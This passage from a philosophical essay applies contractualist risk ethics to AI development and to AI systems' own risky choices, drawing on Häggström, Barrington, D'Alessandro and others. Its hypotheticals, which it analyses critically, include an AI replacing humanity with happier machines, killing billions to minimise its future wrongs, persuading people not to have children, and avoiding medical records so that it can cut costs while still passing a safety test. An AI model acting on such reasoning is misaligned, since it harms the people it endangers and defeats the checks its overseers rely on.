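A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent before a risky operation, but AI companies have not asked the people they endanger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of your closest relatives. The driver asks your permission, and you refuse. Häggström argues that the head of an AI company has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because the company head risks far more lives without asking and nobody can reliably estimate the danger. He concludes that building ever more powerful systems without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible.

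Häggström does not argue as a contractualist either, but contractualists can easily explain the taxi case. A passenger with 40 years left loses nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes. AI may offer its users a much larger benefit, so the comparison supports Häggström's conclusion only if AI's benefits are small compared with the risk, which Bostrom denies.

Häggström doubts that we can apply the medical idea of informed consent to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that without a veto it would not be informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks no country has yet held such an election.

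Contractualism does not require actual consent, because a stronger complaint can defeat anyone's objection. This avoids the problem of giving everyone a veto, but the result can differ from a vote. In the invented case, people who voted according to their own prospects would reject development by a huge majority, yet the ex ante test favours it for the sake of the patient. Even if they voted for it, the vote alone would not justify the risk to a child too young to take part.

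Contractualists still have a reason to care about how the decision is made. The test requires probability estimates, and many of these now come from companies that expect to profit. Anyone at risk could reasonably reject a principle that let a company judge both how dangerous its system was and how much danger was acceptable. Häggström similarly argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

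Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure was 2 per cent. Häggström declines to give his, but says that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time, because if each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. As in the lockdown case, a contractualist has reason to consider the releases together, since the same people bear all the risks.

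Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, propose the much stricter standard of developing AI slowly until the risk of extinction is negligible, for example under 0.001 per cent per century. They do not derive this standard from contractualism, and the ex ante test would set no fixed limit, because it depends on what people lose by waiting. In the invented case, a 0.001 per cent risk shortens the child's expected life by about five hours. The patient would lose much more if the developers waited until the risk was that low.

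### Happy machines

Some people defend the risk by appealing to beings who do not yet exist. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarians have too much influence in AI companies. If AI systems could be conscious and much happier than humans, total well-being might be greatest if they received nearly all resources, or even replaced us. Someone who accepted this could prefer risking human survival to a safe future with fewer happy machines.

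The essay's evidence about companies is weaker than its point about the theory. It describes several senior staff members' links to effective altruism, which it calls utilitarian-aligned, and reports one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. But it concedes that the people it names may not endorse this. Utilitarians can also have strong reasons for caution. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

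Contractualists reject the argument at an earlier step, because machines that are never created have no more complaint than people who are never born, however many machines there might be. AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion but recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are to them. Eigenism favours humans over machines, but it seems to let a developer in California give less weight to the death of a stranger in another country than to that of a friend, whereas contractualism requires the developer to justify the risk to both.

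### If others would build it anyway

Developers often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same systems. On the ex ante formula, this is a good defence. Suppose no patient's claim is strong enough to justify a 5 per cent risk, but five companies are each ready to impose it. If one withdraws, the other four go ahead and the child still loses 3 expected years. His prospect is the same whatever that company does, so he has no complaint against it. The same is true of the other four, so he has no complaint against any of them.

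Giving extra weight to harms that people cause doesn't change this, because a multiple of zero is zero. The better reply is to apply the test to principles. Compare a principle that allows each company to build whenever others would with one that forbids all of them to build. The child has a complaint of 3 against the first principle, and no company can defend that principle by pointing to the others, because the second forbids the others to build too.

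Häggström also rejects the "someone else will" defence. He lists it among the reasons companies race, but adds that explaining behaviour is not the same as excusing it. He compares a company that reasons this way to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would do better if they all cooperated.

It remains unclear what a company should do if the others won't follow the better principle. Stopping alone may cost its owners and staff a great deal without making anyone safer, so they could reasonably reject a duty to do it. It would be harder for them to reject a duty to stop if the others did and to try to get the others to stop. Statements by the heads of some companies suggest there is some hope of an agreement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2026 that "we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Christiano thinks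 a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, though he does not say how many of them do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Christiano also gives a reason to doubt that rivals would make the same progress without help. He thinks leading companies protect their research so poorly that competitors could quickly steal their methods, and that the leading companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can secure them. If he is right, a company that says others would build the systems anyway may be making this true through its own research.

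Some developers make the stronger claim that they reduce the danger by taking part, because they are more careful than their rivals. If a careful company's entry cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4, the child gains 0.6 expected years, and the test would favour its entry even if its owners made a fortune. This justification depends on whether the claim is true. Häggström points out that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group could sincerely believe that it would build AI more safely while adding another competitor to the race.

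*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, without relying on contractualism, that advanced AI carries several independent catastrophic risks, including deliberate misuse of systems that work as intended, and that companies in a race give less priority to reducing them. Suppose there are three such risks of 2 per cent each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9 per cent. If racing raises each risk to 3 per cent, the total rises to 8.7 per cent, and the child loses another 1.7 expected years if each catastrophe would kill everyone. A company that made its own systems perfectly obedient might remove one of the risks, but people could still misuse those systems. To justify to the child its decision to join the race, the company would have to show that its extra care reduces the risk by more than the haste it causes in others increases it.

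## Could an AI system apply the ex ante test to its own choices?

A company decides once whether to release an AI system, but the system may then make millions of smaller risky decisions itself, such as how to drive a van or which medicine to recommend. A rule such as "do not kill" is not enough to guide these decisions, because nearly anything the system does could contribute to somebody's death. Its developers also have to tell it how much risk of killing it may take.

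### Rules against killing

Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that developers should train advanced systems never to do certain things, whatever the benefit. If a system concludes that it ought to kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a good reason. An absolute constraint would also stop a system from replacing humanity with happier machines, even if it had correctly calculated that doing so would increase total well-being.

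Barrington admits that such constraints have trouble with risk. A ban on acts that are certain to kill would let a system take a 99 per cent chance of killing someone, while a ban on any risk would stop it from driving to the supermarket. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a cut-off between these extremes would be arbitrary and would leave some choices unsettled. For example, a rule that permits only acts that are 99.99 per cent safe gives a system no reason to prefer one forbidden act to another, even if it has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

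Barrington proposes giving each act two scores, one for how far we can expect it to violate the system's duties and one for its expected value. The system rounds the first score and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose it rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death. A drive with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the system may go if the trip is worthwhile. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people is one expected death, which doesn't round to zero. A rule that ignored all tiny probabilities would ignore both risks.

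Small risks can still add up. Barrington notes that an agent could replace one act that is certain to kill someone with n acts that each have a 1/n chance of doing so, and suggests allowing less risk to an agent that has already taken some. For a busy system, this could soon bring back the paralysis. Suppose a system takes 100 million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a stranger. If a limit of 0.005 expected deaths applies to its running total, it has to stop after five million actions, or 72 minutes. To keep it running for a year, its developers would have to allow about 36 expected deaths and justify that number.

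Rounding also produces a conflict like the one in the glass boxes case. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a hundred-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, so he ought not to fire, whichever chamber is loaded. But if a 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, he ought to fire because he might save many lives. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would call this irrational. Barrington argues that systems with absolute constraints would not behave irrationally, although they would violate a standard axiom of decision theory.

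Developers could avoid cut-offs by telling the system to minimise the killing it can expect to do, but this would turn the constraint into a goal. A system that expected to kill two people next year could then kill one person now to avoid killing those two. D'Alessandro describes an extreme version, in which a system believes that creating people wrongs them, because every life contains harms that nobody consented to in advance. It expects humans to use it to create perhaps 10²³ new beings. If it aims only to minimise its own future wrongs, it may do best by painlessly killing the ten billion people who would order it to create these beings.

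The ex ante test would not recommend this. Each of the ten billion would have a complaint of nearly 10, and beings who never come to exist would have none. An ex ante measure also helps answer a related argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. They argue that everyday actions change who meets and when they conceive, and so cause people to exist who will suffer harms. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we ought to do as little as possible. D'Alessandro accepts the reply that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A system could therefore run an errand even though doing so might change who is born.

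Later work has tended to restrict the absolute rule. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rank a system's requirements so that no amount of success on a lower one makes up for failing a higher one. They point out that a robot with "do not kill" at the top might refuse to drive to get coffee. They prefer to start with a rule that the system must shut down when told to, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, as they do when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

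Another approach is to forbid only deliberate harm. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an AI agent that follows deontological ethics, which is based on duties and constraints. The constitution prohibits murder, torture and intentional harm to innocents "regardless of expected benefits or costs". Accidentally hitting a pedestrian with a van is not murder, so this prohibition leaves the ordinary risks of driving to other rules. The constitution also rejects any principle that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply this clause to driving, a system would need a contractualist account of risk.

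### What a contractualist rule would compute

The ex ante test never adds complaints together, so a system following it would need only one calculation for each position people could be in, however many people shared that position. A system driving a delivery van, for example, could compare a typical pedestrian's prospects with a typical customer's.

In 2024 some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, proposed a broadly contractualist target. They thought that a system should follow standards suited to its role, rather than maximise everyone's combined preferences, and that people should be able to justify those standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject. They left the algorithms to later work.

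Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that systems should approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach, spending more computation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. In their formalisation, the ideal agreement is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains. The system chooses a method, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, to maximise

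E[(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C]

Here Δu₁ is the first person's gain compared with having no agreement, C is the cost of using the method, and E means the average over what the system is uncertain about, including what other people want.

This formula handles probability, but it combines people's gains before averaging over outcomes, as ex post contractualists do. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 points to one of two people and nothing to the other, while the alternative gives each of them 1 point for certain. The product for the toss is zero whichever way the coin lands, so the formula ranks the certain point higher. An ex ante contractualist would average first and choose the toss, which is worth 5 points to each person. Under the formula, anyone who cannot gain, such as the Amish farmer under the flight path, can also veto a proposal. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would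 still hold with a different objective, including Scanlon's.

Researchers tested the idea by prompting four language models to reason in different ways. They developed the prompts on 130 cases, then used 240 cases about choices an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Following rules used little text but often gave the wrong answer when breaking a rule would have benefited everyone. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most text. Models that first chose between these methods were usually accurate and used an amount of text between the two. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. The cases varied the rule, the harm and benefit, and who gained, but not how likely the harm was.

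Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a simpler formula. It scores an option by the total predicted well-being of the person who does worst under it, with later periods counting for less. They call their versions of ethical theories caricatures. In their only worked example, the choice is whether to penalise just two extremists on a social network or also the user who connects them to moderates. Looking two steps ahead favours penalising all three, while looking ten steps ahead favours penalising just the extremists. The example scores options by the whole network's welfare, so it doesn't test the contractualist formula.

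The person who does worst does not always have the strongest complaint. Suppose one option leaves Ann at 1 point and Bob at 10, and another leaves Ann at 1.1 and Bob at 2. The formula chooses the second option, where Ann gains a tenth of a point and Bob loses 8 points. A contractualist who compares losses would choose the first. The formula also scores only one predicted course of events, so a system that used it under uncertainty would still have to choose whether to average over possible outcomes before comparing people (ex ante) or after (ex post).

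*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) presents a model that is closer to Scanlon's theory. It represents each person's objection as a separate argument based on a value such as privacy, and the argument with the greatest weight decides the outcome, however many arguments oppose it. In the paper's example, a household robot knows that one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the other partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the robot keeps the secret. The paper illustrates the method with this example and reports no experiment.

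The model has no probabilities, and adding them would be hard because its weights only rank reasons. Multiplying a weight by a probability would be meaningless without first replacing the weights with quantities. The model also discards any reason whose weight is below a set limit. If a system discounted deaths by their probability, it would discard a one-in-a-billion risk of death before comparing it with other reasons. If it didn't, even the slightest risk of death would outweigh any convenience. The paper acknowledges that assessing one action at a time leaves out cumulative effects, and that people could win arguments by misstating their preferences.

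None of these methods determines which objections are reasonable. D'Alessandro accepts that few people would agree to a principle requiring human extinction, but thinks that a system completely certain of its principles might dismiss their objections as irrational. He also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's conclusion that contractualism offers no obvious objection to voluntary extinction. A very persuasive system might then talk people out of having children without violating its own standards. The 2024 proposal partly answers these problems because people would negotiate the standards and the system would only apply them.

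D'Alessandro's criticism of theories that do not add up harms across people applies less well to the ex ante test. If a system had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, some of these theories would require it to toss a coin weighted by the numbers, which would select extinction one time in three. The ex ante test would always rule out extinction, because it makes some people's prospects worse and nobody's better. The test works less well for harms that a system causes a little at a time.

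### A hundred million actions a day

The system that takes 100 million actions a day might run a delivery service with ten million users in a country of 100 million people. Each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, who could be anybody in the country. A slower mode would remove the risk but delay the user by an amount worth one cent per action. If we value a death at 12 million dollars, the expected harm from each action is 1.2 cents. Adding up expected harm therefore favours the slower mode, which would prevent about 36 deaths a year.

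If the system applies the ex ante test to each action, it stays in the fast mode. One fast action gives each person an expected loss of about a hundred-millionth of a cent, far less than the one cent the user would lose from the delay. The result hardly improves if the system assesses a year-long policy. Each person's expected loss rises to $4.38, but a typical user takes 3,650 actions a year and would lose $36.50 from the delays. The user's complaint against the slower mode is still much stronger, even after subtracting the benefit of her own greater safety.

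Suppose the same system runs ten such services, and each person uses exactly one of them. Everyone is exposed to the risks of all ten but is delayed only by the one she uses, so the slower mode leaves each person $7.30 a year better off.

| What the test assesses | Each person's expected loss in fast mode | Cost of slow mode to each user | Ex ante test | Adding up expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
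| One action | About a hundred-millionth of a cent | 1 cent | Fast | Slow |
| One service for a year | $4.38 | $36.50 | Fast | Slow |
| All ten services for a year | $43.80 | $36.50 | Slow | Slow |

The test depends least on summed harm when it is applied to single actions, but there it leaves out the deaths. When it is applied to the whole deployment, it gives the right answer here, but only because everyone then has the same prospects and the test agrees with the sum. If one million heavy users accounted for all the actions of all ten services, each would lose $3,650 a year from the delays. The test would then favor the fast mode even for the whole deployment, although about 365 people a year would be expected to die.

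There are good reasons to assess the deployment anyway. As with lockdowns, the same people bear all the risks. A driver controls only her own trips, but one set of instructions governs every copy of an AI system, so its developers are in the position of James's traffic authority. Drawing the boundary around one company would let developers escape the test by dividing the services among ten companies, each of which could justify the fast mode. A principle for all such systems would avoid this. Even then, as with pooled activities, the developers could not defend the fast mode by citing all the benefits of the services, because the slower mode would provide those benefits too.

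Ex post contractualists also have to choose the level at which to assess complaints, as they did for the counties of California. Under Rüger's formula, the complaint against one action in the fast mode is 0.00000001 points, but the complaint against one service's use of that mode for a year is almost exactly 10. If the system assessed the year, it would have to use the slower mode even if this cost each user thousands of dollars. If it assessed single actions, it would permit the same deaths as the ex ante test.

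A copy of the system making one delivery cannot work out everyone's prospects under the whole deployment, but the developers could do this once and give each copy a price for risk. If the price is 1.2 cents for each one-in-a-billion chance of a death, a copy will accept a delay that costs one cent to avoid such a chance. This applies the Hand formula in the way James allows officials to, and it resembles Levine and colleagues' proposal that systems store the results of earlier bargaining as rules.

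As in the Neighbours case, the price would have to rise if the risk were concentrated. If all the danger from one service fell on a million people living near its depots, the price under the ex ante test would be about 12 cents an action, ten times the price calculated by adding up expected harm.

The weight an AI system gives to a risk should not depend on its user's taste for risk if other people bear the danger. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) distinguishes AI agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk from those that act as tools, with attitudes that developers set or tightly limit. In the paper's example, Nate would take an even chance of getting into an excellent restaurant, while Kate would book a mediocre one. An assistant could copy each of them, because only their own dinners are at stake. But a stranger on the road has not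 accepted a reckless user's preferences, and could reasonably reject a principle that let those preferences determine how fast a van drives.

As in the glass boxes case, the test also gives a system a reason not to find out who is at risk. It might permit a cheaper packing chemical that is sure to kill the one customer in a million who is allergic to it, but only if the system had not opened the medical records that identify her. Developers who trained the system to cut costs while passing the test would encourage it to leave those records closed. Frick's requirement to gather whatever information others can reasonably expect one to gather would be stricter for a machine that can search a million records for a few dollars than for a human shopkeeper. But customers might object to a delivery company reading their medical records, so the developers would have to weigh that complaint too, or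 have the system use the safer chemical without checking the records.
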